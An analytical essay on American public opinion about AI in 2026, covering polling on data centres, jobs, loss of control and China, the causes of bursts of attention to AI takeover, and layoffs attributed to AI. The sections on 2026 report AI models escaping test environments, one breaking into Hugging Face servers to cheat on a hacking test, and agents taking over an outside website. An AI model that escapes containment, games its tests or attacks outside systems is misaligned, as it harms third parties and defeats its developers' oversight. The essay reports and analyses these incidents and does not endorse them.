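Voters did act on these objections when they could vote on data centres directly. By Mills's count, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centres, passing 27 measures against them and defeating 13 in their favour. (Reason counts two exceptions instead of one.) These places were not a random sample of the country, since a town with no data centre in prospect has little reason to hold such a vote. The results are still consistent with Cygnal's 1 percent, because a ballot measure puts one issue in front of the voter, as a direct poll question does, whereas a candidate stands for dozens. People who rarely think about an issue may still act on it when it is put to them directly.

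It is harder to say whether data centres helped any candidate. In the August survey, 48 percent of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the local Democrat for the House of Representatives and 25 percent for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with a Democratic vote after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This doesn't show that the issue won Democrats votes, because voters may have chosen the Democrat first and then adopted the candidate's position on data centres. Reason, by contrast, cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. That evidence is also weak, because candidates in difficult races may have been more willing to try a new subject.

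### Job loss, loss of control and China compared

Most polls that ask about specific dangers find more people worried about jobs than about losing control of AI. Three polls from the weeks before the election put the two side by side:

| Poll | What respondents judged | Jobs | Loss of control or extinction | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Whether AI threatens workers; whether it could get out of control and endanger humankind | 84% | 62% | No figure |
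| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | Whether there is a high risk | 65% | 33% (extinction) | No figure |
| AP-NORC, September | Whether it is extremely or very important for the government to act | About 80% | About 80% | Slightly under 50% |

The wording of the questions explains the gap between the two Ipsos polls on loss of control. Someone who thinks there is a one in fifty chance that AI will endanger humankind can honestly say that it "could", but would probably not call that a high risk. Extinction is also a narrower outcome than danger, and it is still remarkable that a third of the public sees a high risk of it. Advocates who want to show that most Americans fear AI takeover will quote the 62 percent who said AI could endanger humankind, and opponents will quote the 33 percent who saw a high risk of extinction. Neither number is wrong, although not all answers about extinction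 concern takeover.

Unlike the other polls, the AP-NORC poll found no gap between jobs and control. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. According to the AP's report on Boston 25 News, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the workforce. This can be consistent with the other polls, because people can think one danger much less likely than another and still want the government to work equally hard on both, for instance because the less likely one would do more harm.

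The wording may also have raised both figures. Few people would say in public that AI should escape human control, or that the government should leave workers unprotected. But a reasonable person can oppose "competing with other countries like China", and some respondents did. A schoolteacher in Utah told the AP that she couldn't see why the United States had to do something just because a rival was doing it. Pollsters could compare the goals more fairly by asking people how much speed, money or convenience they would give up for each one.

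CNBC came closer to this in October by making voters choose between two of the goals. Its pollsters asked 1,000 registered voters whether to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules or continue so as not to fall behind China. UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* reports that 52 percent preferred the pause and 32 percent wanted to continue. I would give this result more weight than the AP-NORC figures in judging whether voters put safety ahead of the race, because respondents could not have both. However, the pause would last only until Congress acted, and voters who imagined a delay of a few months might answer differently if they expected Congress to take five years.

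None of these polls asked people directly how much they fear falling behind China in AI, but two included related questions. Fox News reports that in its April poll of 1,001 registered voters, 38 percent said AI helps American competitiveness with other countries, 32 percent said it hurts and 29 percent saw no difference. Competitiveness was the only one of six areas where more people expected help than harm; on job creation, 56 percent saw harm and 21 percent help. The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll asked about American technological dominance as a possible benefit of AI, and fewer than a third thought it highly likely, according to *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech account of the poll on iDNES.cz.

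Pollsters tend to list competition with China among AI's benefits and goals rather than its dangers, and researchers who count harms in the news also leave it out. Someone who says AI helps the country compete might be calm about China or terrified of it, so the evidence that Americans worry less about China than about job loss or AI takeover is suggestive at best. There is better evidence that they rank competing with China lower as a goal.

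The three dangers also leave out some of the public's worries. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, the risk rated high by the most people was that AI would hack secure computer systems (73 percent), according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Sixty-two percent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. The hacking answer is hard to classify because respondents may have pictured a criminal using an AI system or a system acting by itself, and only the second resembles a takeover.

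### What changed in a year

General unease about AI grew between 2025 and 2026, when the share of Americans telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent. Two readings are weak evidence of a trend, but eight points is more than sampling error would normally produce in a survey of ordinary size. By September 2026, 70 percent of the more than 7,000 adults in an NBC News poll said they were more worried than excited about AI, according to KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026).

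Fear that AI could escape control barely changed in Reuters/Ipsos polls between August 2025 and October 2026, even though the leaders of AI companies began calling for a slowdown during that time. Their warnings may have reached people who already agreed with them. The question may also be too blunt to detect a change. Someone who thought loss of control was barely possible in 2025 and likely in 2026 would have said yes both times, so worry could have deepened a good deal without changing the total. To tell these explanations apart, pollsters would need to ask repeatedly how likely people think loss of control is, or how soon they expect it.

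*Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), a report from the polling project Navigator Research, found that 16 percent of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September 2026, up from less than 8 percent in December 2025. AI still ranked far behind jobs and the cost of living. Over the same nine months, opposition to local data centres jumped and opinions of AI became much less favourable.

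Almost none of this appeared in answers to Gallup's open question about the most important problem. According to Gallup (2026), 1 percent of respondents named technology in December 2025. From January to July 2026, the share was below half a percent in every month except April, when it returned to 1 percent. China never exceeded 1 percent either. In a sample of 1,000 people, these changes in technology's share amount to a few respondents, so the April figure is no sign of growth. The most likely explanation for the difference from Navigator's result is that many people who hadn't listed AI among their concerns now rank it near the middle, which a question about the single most important problem can't detect.

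By October 2026 AI had not risen in the public's priorities anywhere near as much as crime did around the American crime legislation of the late 1960s. If Baumgartner and Jones's account of attention to crime is a good model, the surge in public attention to AI had not yet begun. But AI may affect voters through prices and jobs without their ever naming it as a concern, whereas crime is easy to name.

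### Differences by party

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans on almost every question, though the size of the gap varies:

| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is very important to my vote (Pew Research Center) | 54% | 34% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | About 75% | About 50% |
| AI is bad for society (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 63% | 47% |
| High risk of greater economic inequality (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 66% | 36% |
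| High risk that people can't make decisions without AI (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 68% | 55% |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 40% | 24% |
| Oppose data centres in my community (August survey in Talking Points Memo) | 76% | 52% |

Pew grouped voters by the candidate they supported and the other pollsters grouped them by party, but the pattern is the same. The 20-point gap in the first row exaggerates the difference over AI in particular. Supporters of Democratic candidates called an average of 9.4 of Pew's 16 issues very important, compared with 7.3 for supporters of Republican candidates, an average gap of 13 points per issue. So a good part of the gap on AI may come from Democrats' greater readiness to call issues important in 2026, or from a list that happened to include more of the issues they care about.

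Democrats and Republicans agree most about jobs and human control of AI. Majorities of both parties saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and the AP-NORC poll found that most people in both parties thought it highly important to protect workers and keep AI under human control. They disagreed more about the other goals, with Republicans more likely to stress economic growth and competition with countries like China, and Democrats more likely to stress environmental harm.

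Competition with China seems to matter to President Trump's most committed supporters. CNBC found that nearly 55 percent of people who identify with his MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27 percent favoured a pause, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). That is nearly the reverse of the electorate as a whole. But 40 percent of the same group opposed a data centre within 10 miles of their home, and 29 percent supported one.

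Democrats worry more than Republicans about extinction from AI, even though right-leaning outlets gave existential risk slightly more room than left-leaning ones did in 2022–2024. If news coverage were the main influence, the gap should run the other way. Republicans may instead be taking their cue from Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and argued that a slowdown would help China. Democrats may also distrust AI more because they distrust the president who promotes it. The coverage figures are older than the polls and don't measure who read the articles, so the gap is a puzzle for the agenda-setting account more than a refutation of it.

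Neither party has gained much trust on AI, though the result again depends on which answers a poll offers. When Fox News asked in April which party would handle AI better, 51 percent chose the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans, leaving almost nobody undecided. The AP-NORC poll let people reject both parties, and about four in ten did. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped. I think the AP-NORC result is closer to the truth than the Fox result, which makes voters look as if they have taken sides on AI.

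### Differences by age

Younger Americans are the most negative about AI. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 65 percent of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 59 percent of those in their thirties and 53 percent of those 40 or older. The AP-NORC poll also found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over. In the Fox News poll, more voters under 30 saw harm than help in each of the six areas, including competitiveness with other countries. The same was true of voters 65 and over, except on competitiveness.

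Fear of job loss may explain part of the difference between age groups, since people under 30 have most of their working lives ahead of them. Mills quotes a campaign adviser who met younger union members in Michigan worried about the careers they were just beginning. But fear for jobs in general can't explain all of the difference, because majorities of every age group in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing. Party may also explain some of it, since about seven in ten voters under 30 backed the Democratic candidate for the House in November, and Democrats of all ages are more negative about AI.

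Young people's opinions also count for less in elections, because only about one in ten midterm voters was under 30. But if people under 30 were a fifth of the adults in a poll and a tenth of the voters, reweighting the ABC/Post/Ipsos results to match the electorate would lower the 57 percent who call AI bad for society by only about one point.

### Other countries

A search found no survey outside the United States that asked people to compare job loss, competition with China and loss of control. The best available comparison comes from an open question that Gallup put to about 1,000 people aged 15 or older in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) lists the economy, work, governance and safety as the leading concerns. In the median country, 23 percent named an economic problem such as rising prices or low wages, according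 to Semafor's *Economic worries top list of world's concerns, report finds* (2026).

Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that the United States was one of only nine countries where people named politics first. Only in Taiwan did a significantly larger share name politics than in the United States, which Axios connects with the political pressure the island faces from China. Presumably the Taiwanese were thinking more of their independence than of the race to build better AI. People nearly everywhere answer this question with what troubles them day to day, so Americans are probably not unusual in rarely mentioning AI. These answers can't show how worried people abroad are about AI.

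## What makes attention to AI takeover rise and fall

Attention to AI takeover comes in bursts, although the share of Americans who think AI could get out of control has barely changed. In September 2026, a warning posted on X by a little-known researcher drew more than 150 million views in two days.

The two largest bursts of attention to AI takeover so far came in the spring of 2023 and between July and September 2026, with a smaller one in the autumn of 2025. The two largest are hard to compare because researchers measured the 2023 burst by counting news articles, while the best figures for 2026 are views of posts on X. The recurring triggers are warnings by people inside the industry, releases of new AI models, and incidents in which AI systems do something their developers did not want.

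### The warnings of 2023 and the quiet that followed

The first burst of attention began in 2023 with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The institute asked developers for a six-month pause in training their most powerful systems. Techdirt's *2023*, a critical history of that year's "AI panic", dates the letter to 22 March. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. At the end of that month, leading figures in the field signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

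The sentence was short because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it, and because the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, did not want to push a long list of interventions (CJR's *Q&A*, 2023). In Entman's terms, the frame was incomplete because it included a harm but no cause or remedy. The statement's brevity made it easy to sign and print, but it gave legislators no proposal to vote on.

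A University of Nottingham blog post reports that a search of the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" found more than 2,000 articles. This total gives one measure of the peak in attention, but it doesn't show how steeply coverage rose. On the day of the search, many British newspapers were reporting a warning from an adviser to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years.

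*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) provides a better measure of change. It analysed 5,846 articles from popular free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after the release, and the proportion of articles that associated AI with danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. These figures imply about twelve times as many articles associating AI with danger, mostly because AI news of every kind increased. Not all of these dangers involved takeover. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that in Sweden, articles about long-term risks increased less after January 2023 than articles about short-term risks.

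The alarm then subsided, though we found no continuous count of takeover stories from 2023 to 2026 and no data on web searches. According to Freethink, people came to see AI more as an opportunity than a threat, and campaigners switched from talking about extinction and superintelligence to talking about "national security". If campaigners did change their language, a keyword search for "extinction" would exaggerate the decline in attention.

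Insiders kept issuing warnings during the quiet period. In May 2024 Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, resigned from OpenAI and publicly complained that the company had neglected safety. His post drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left the same month. Lichtenberg thinks much of the public took these departures for boardroom drama, because OpenAI's directors had fired and reinstated its chief executive six months earlier.

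Takeover returned to the news in the autumn of 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title summarises its argument, and the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The closest measure of this smaller burst of attention is CARMA's finding that loss of human oversight was the dominant risk in AI coverage in 2025. But that finding covers the whole year, so it cannot isolate the effect of either publication.

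### The summer and autumn of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. During testing, Mythos had got out of its closed environment, reached the open internet and posted on public web pages without being told to. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) notes that this information was deep inside a 244-page technical document and got almost no reaction.

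A similar event in July got far more attention. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform that hosts over a million AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Five days later OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and apparently attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Anthropic then reviewed its records and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations. By 6 August Meta had also disclosed one such case.

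Outside investigators later reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had taken part in the attack. A researcher then presented evidence that other OpenAI agents had been on the internet since May and had taken over an abandoned German-language wiki about programming, according to enikos.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αρχίζει να ξεφεύγει από τον ανθρώπινο έλεγχο*, a Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis.

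Meanwhile, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support ways of deliberately slowing development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training new models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and posted his warning on X. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development soon afterwards, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Figures on public attention exist for some of these moments:

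| Moment | Measure of attention | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of spring 2023 | Over 2,000 articles in Nexis by 8 June (University of Nottingham) | One total, with no earlier count for comparison |
| Leike's resignation, May 2024 | 6.1 million views on X (Lichtenberg) | Counts views, not people |
| Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours (Lichtenberg) | Counts views, not people |
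| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Over 150 million views in two days | Counts views, not people |

The last figure comes from Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so one person can supply several, and people who scroll past in disbelief are counted too. Lichtenberg overlooks this when he treats the views as over 100 million accounts saying they take the danger seriously. Even so, Coxon's post had about 25 times as many views as Leike's and 150 times as many as Sharma's, and those gaps are too large to be explained by how X counts views.

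### Warnings by insiders

A warning from an AI company's researcher makes news because the researcher seems to know the subject and to be acting against his own interest. Such warnings are also short and often include a number. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains p(doom), the industry's shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. It adds that there is no scientific way to determine these odds, and that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation.

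In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at over 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Hinton had already given 10 to 20 percent, and that Amodei had spoken of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Since such numbers were not new, the content of the warning explains little of its reach. Hubinger's endorsement may have helped, because reporters could check a departing employee's claim against the word of a senior colleague who was staying.

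Broadcasters also covered the story. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) took up just over seven minutes of an hour-long programme the day after the resignation. By then the post had passed 70 million views, according to PBS News Hour. CNN and Fox News interviewed Coxon. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet that was hostile to him, cites a count of 22 governors, senators and representatives who responded with calls to regulate AI. All but three were Democrats, and the exceptions included the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell".

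Such a warning holds attention longer when someone gives reporters a next step to cover. Sunak's adviser had spoken of what AI might be able to do within two years, but when those two years ended in June 2025, there was no event for journalists to report. Coxon's resignation led to interviews, congressional briefings and talks about a bill, but no published figures show how many people were still reading about him a month later. Forlini complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do. That is partly unfair, because Coxon's post mentioned a temporary ban on making models more capable. However, such a ban is a task for governments, so the suggestion is of little use to a worried reader.

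### New models

A new model release is the easiest of the three triggers for a news desk to cover, because the company chooses the date and provides the claims. Technology and business reporters then repeat those claims, mostly about what the model can do for customers.

Releases therefore increase takeover coverage mainly by increasing AI coverage as a whole. The clearest case is ChatGPT, which six months after its launch was getting about as much media attention as cryptocurrencies had in 2021, when the price of Bitcoin peaked, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The rise lasted for months, longer than the rush of views after any resignation, but the strongest warnings of extinction came only towards the end, after insiders had begun to speak out.

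A model can also frighten people directly. In February 2023 the *New York Times* published a conversation in which Microsoft's new Bing chatbot tried to break up a columnist's marriage. According to Freethink, Microsoft's chief technology officer called it one of the paper's most-read stories ever. Readers could picture the conversation because many of them had used a chatbot. Mythos, by contrast, did something much closer to what takeover theorists fear, but readers had no transcript and the announcement was not prominent. "AI is out of control" was not among the four most common narratives in CARMA's figures for the first half of 2026, which include the month Mythos was released.

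### Incidents

Unlike the other two triggers, an incident has a victim and a date, so politicians can ask who was responsible without settling whether superintelligence is possible. On 3 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. On 10 August, 19 Democratic members of the House wrote to the Speaker to demand public hearings (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They cited the attacks first and then job losses, so an incident can also give politicians an occasion to raise other complaints about AI.

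Most incidents fade quickly or get no attention at all. Digital Spirits lists several from the preceding nine months, three of which make a useful comparison with the attack on Hugging Face:

| Incident | Harm to a real organisation | AI acted without human direction | Developer publicised it | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state hackers use Claude, reported November 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Front-page news, little urgency a month later |
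| Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican agencies, winter 2025–26 | Yes | No | No dedicated announcement | Little coverage |
| Mythos leaves its test environment, April 2026 | None reported | Yes | Inside a long document | Little coverage |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Official demands for answers within two weeks |

The Mexican attack was probably the most damaging of the four, since the thieves took hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims, but it did not get the most attention. Digital Spirits concludes that who tells the story matters as much as what happened, and that the July attack became big news partly because AI companies stressed its importance. But Anthropic had also publicised the Chinese operation, which drew less attention. The difference may be that people directed Claude in that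 operation, which made it a story about misuse and China, while nobody told OpenAI's models to attack anyone.

Only the Hugging Face case combined a real victim, a system acting by itself and a developer who announced it. That pattern is suggestive, but four cases are weak evidence, and Digital Spirits chose them to explain why the last one drew attention. The Hugging Face attack was also technically more serious than the other cases in which models escaped from tests.

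*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) describes three reactions to the attack. Enthusiasts, including Hugging Face's own chief executive, marvelled that the models could do it. Campaigners such as Andrea Miotti of ControlAI saw it as confirmation of the danger of AI takeover and renewed their call for a ban on superintelligence. Many security specialists blamed OpenAI, which had lowered the models' safeguards for the test, and one of them called the episode a containment failure "with the safeties turned off". A newspaper could therefore report the attack at length without presenting it as a sign of AI takeover.

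### Why 2026 went further than 2023

In 2023 the public warnings were about future systems. By September 2026 developers had reported that several of their own AI systems had defied them. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called the Hugging Face attack a turning point and the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. The attack was harder to dismiss than a forecast, because the company that admitted it had a strong interest in protecting its reputation.

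The companies were less forthcoming than the word "disclosed" suggests. Hugging Face went public first, suspected a leading AI company and reported the break-in to law enforcement, so OpenAI may have expected others to trace the attack to its models. Anthropic failed to notice its own three cases for months. When OpenAI described an "unprecedented cyber incident", quoted in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), it was trying to explain an attack the public already knew about.

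Lichtenberg proposes a different explanation, that Coxon's audience was already angry with the industry. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not yet a political issue. Opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned and drew little attention, and by September opposition was widespread. But the July incidents also fall between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, so comparing the two resignations cannot separate the effect of the incidents from that of the backlash.

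The employees' letter came out after the Hugging Face attack and well into the backlash against data centres, and its 1,100 signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. By Lichtenberg's account, it drew a far smaller political response than one 27-year-old did. This is limited evidence that documented harm and an unfriendly public were not enough to cause a reaction like September's, though they may have made it possible.

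Chance may explain some of the rest. Lichtenberg draws on the idea of an availability cascade, from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People who hear a claim repeatedly find it more plausible because it is familiar, then repeat it and make it familiar to others. A post that happens to reach enough people early can start this process while an almost identical post does not. Cascades can spread both true and false claims, so 150 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right or wrong.

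### Downs's cycle and focusing events

A shortage of new events explains the decline in attention after the 2023 burst more simply than Downs's issue-attention cycle does. The burst resembles the start of his cycle, with alarmed discovery in the spring and a loss of interest later. But in his account, attention declines because people realise what they would have to sacrifice for a solution. Developers never carried out the six-month pause, so nobody had given up anything by the time the alarm faded.

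*Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of measles coverage in Bangladesh, cites earlier research which found that coverage jumps when an outbreak begins and increasingly emphasises its severity as the consequences accumulate. Reporters have new cases to cover every day during an outbreak, but a warning of extinction comes with no similar supply of news. The summer of 2026 was different because each company's admission was a new story and raised the question of which company would be next.

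Downs also expected a problem to get only occasional revivals of interest after its decline. If the 2026 burst of attention was larger than that of 2023, as politicians' reactions suggest, it fits his cycle badly. Almost any sequence of peaks would fit if we could call 2023 a false start and 2026 the real alarmed discovery. The training pauses will provide a fairer test, because they impose visible costs. If Downs is right, attention should fall as investors and users notice those costs.

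Attention to AI takeover had not obviously fallen by December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes growing calls for Congress to act and a new group, Irreplaceable, with a seven-figure campaign to halt frontier AI development. But two hearings about advanced chips and China prompted the article, and three months is too short to judge whether interest will last. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports of AI harm into 14 themes and finds that coverage is increasing for some, declining for others and intermittent for the rest. Takeover news since 2023 looks most like the intermittent pattern.

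The idea of a focusing event fits better, except in how visible the event was. In February 2026 CNN interviewed Toner about the risk of a "Hindenburg-style disaster" in AI, a reference to the German airship that burned in front of newsreel cameras in 1937. The Hugging Face attack was much less visible. Nobody died, there was nothing to film, and experts disagreed about the cause. But the public was already interested and organised groups were ready to use the event, two conditions that Birkland considers important. Two members of the House unveiled a bill requiring a way to shut down dangerous AI systems the day after OpenAI's announcement, so they had probably been working on it already.

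Coxon's resignation is the exception. It caused no damage and revealed no accident, so it was not a focusing event in the way a hurricane or an oil spill is. Yet *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that people close to negotiations over a Senate bill called the resignation the main motivation for the bill. News of Senator Josh Hawley's plan to investigate the July attack came out the same week. Perhaps the resignation prompted senators to act on evidence that the attack had already provided. In that case, explaining the surge in attention by accidents alone would date it about seven weeks too early.

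### The argument that the warnings are publicity

Many critics think companies talk about catastrophe because it makes their products look powerful. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls this "doom trolling" in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026). In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers, who cast doubt on evidence of harm. He argues that AI companies instead fill the debate with possible future harms. Klonick uses the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. She reads OpenAI's account of the July attack as both an apology and an advertisement, because it presents the models as too capable to contain.

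The timing gives critics some support, because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's statement as either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing". The Daily Wire calls Coxon's resignation an "op", meant to bring in regulation that would cripple Anthropic's competitors. Its main evidence is that officers of three campaign groups shared his post within 15 minutes, and that an investor in Anthropic had given grants to those groups or their affiliates. Coxon had clearly prepared his announcement, because the *Wall Street Journal* had an exclusive story ready. Such preparation is normal for a whistleblower and does not show that Anthropic was involved. He denied coordinating with anyone, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he had not worked at Anthropic long enough to keep his shares.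 The Daily Wire replies that he may still own shares in OpenAI.

The publicity theory does not easily explain how Anthropic handled Mythos. The model had escaped from its test environment, an ideal story for advertising through fear, but the company left it deep in a technical document. It is also unclear why companies would choose advertising that brings demands from attorneys general, congressional investigations and bans on their main product, though they may have misjudged the consequences. A training pause is harder still to explain as publicity, because the company loses time that its competitors can use, though investors may reward it for looking responsible.

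Some sceptics object to the warnings themselves, not only to the motives behind them. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, compares the claims of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the record of 2023–2025 and argues that talk of extinction distracts people from surveillance and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) presents a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers that found many bold claims about existential risk without supporting evidence. Both appeared before July 2026, so neither could consider that summer's incidents. Those incidents answer only part of the objection, because they show that AI agents can break rules and attack outsiders without orders, but not how a system could get from there to disempowering humanity, a gap that The Daily Wire also points out.

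Klonick's criticism would stand even if every warning were sincere. She accepts that the attack was real and does not think OpenAI staged it. She argues that politicians who imagine an all-powerful machine will ask for a kill switch, when the problem is a company that switched off its own safeguards and failed to secure a test. In her view, that problem calls for independent audits, compulsory incident reports and liability for damage to others.

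## How AI became an issue of jobs, bills and data centres

Alarming estimates of how many jobs machines could take predate the current AI boom. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Three years later, a study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put the figure at 9 percent. Frey and Osborne had rated whole occupations, while the OECD study looked at the tasks individual workers do, and most jobs include some that are hard to automate. Neither figure was a forecast of unemployment, because employers may keep workers who cost less than the machines that could replace them.

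In the 2010s, automation mainly threatened routine jobs in factories and offices. Donald Trump drew on blue-collar anger over automation and globalisation in his 2016 campaign, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Generative AI extended the threat to people who write, analyse and program for a living. A review from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, warns that researchers and journalists may have a "narrator's bias" when they write about AI, because they can easily see that it might do their own jobs.

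### Two predictions

In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. He accused AI companies and the government of "sugar-coating" what was coming. Like the extinction warnings, this one came from an insider and included a number, but it also had a deadline that most readers could expect to live to see.

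In October, aides to Senator Bernie Sanders published a larger number. They warned in the Senate HELP Committee minority staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025) that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, more than half of all jobs in the country. The staff had asked ChatGPT to predict the effects on different kinds of work, according to The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation*. A chatbot learns from text that includes earlier predictions, so its answer is not independent evidence for those predictions.

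The staff report nevertheless had all the elements of a frame in Entman's sense. It named victims (workers whose wages had stagnated while productivity rose), culprits (the "oligarchs" of the title) and an injustice. FOX 29's *Senate report warns AI could eliminate 100M American jobs in next decade* describes the Democrats' remedy, a "robot tax" on companies that replace people with technology. Sanders published an opinion article on the Fox News website the same morning, presumably to reach people who don't usually vote for the left.

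People soon repeated the figure without saying where it came from. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), a study of parliamentary speeches, includes it in an opening sentence that doesn't mention ChatGPT.

In May 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was changing his account. Two months later, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). The unemployment rate was 4.1 percent in October 2026, far below 10 percent. But the five years in Amodei's original prediction do not end until May 2030, so it could still come true.

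### Layoffs that employers blamed on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. In the first half of 2026 employers cited AI more often than any other reason, according to Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026). By October, economic conditions had overtaken it as the leading reason for the year, as The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026) reports. Subtracting the published totals from one another gives the months in between:

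| Period of 2026 | Announced job cuts | Cuts employers attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | 443,604 | 101,743 | 23% |
| July–October | 173,585 | 19,658 | 11% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The AI figures for November and for the year so far come from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the count. It also reports that November's figure was more than 16 times October's, which means that American employers blamed AI for at most about 1,300 job cuts in October, the month before the midterm elections.

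The firm's Andy Challenger said the November rise came largely from consumer-goods makers and insurers, not just technology companies (quoted in Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the example of Procter & Gamble, which plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. One such plan can dominate a month's count even though the company will carry it out over years.

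Employers announced 41 percent fewer job cuts between January and November than a year earlier, but the cuts they attributed to AI rose 160 percent. Most of the overall decline came from the government, which announced 288,628 cuts in the first half of 2025 and 17,790 in the first half of 2026. Without government jobs, announced cuts fell by about 7 percent between those two half-years instead of 40 percent.

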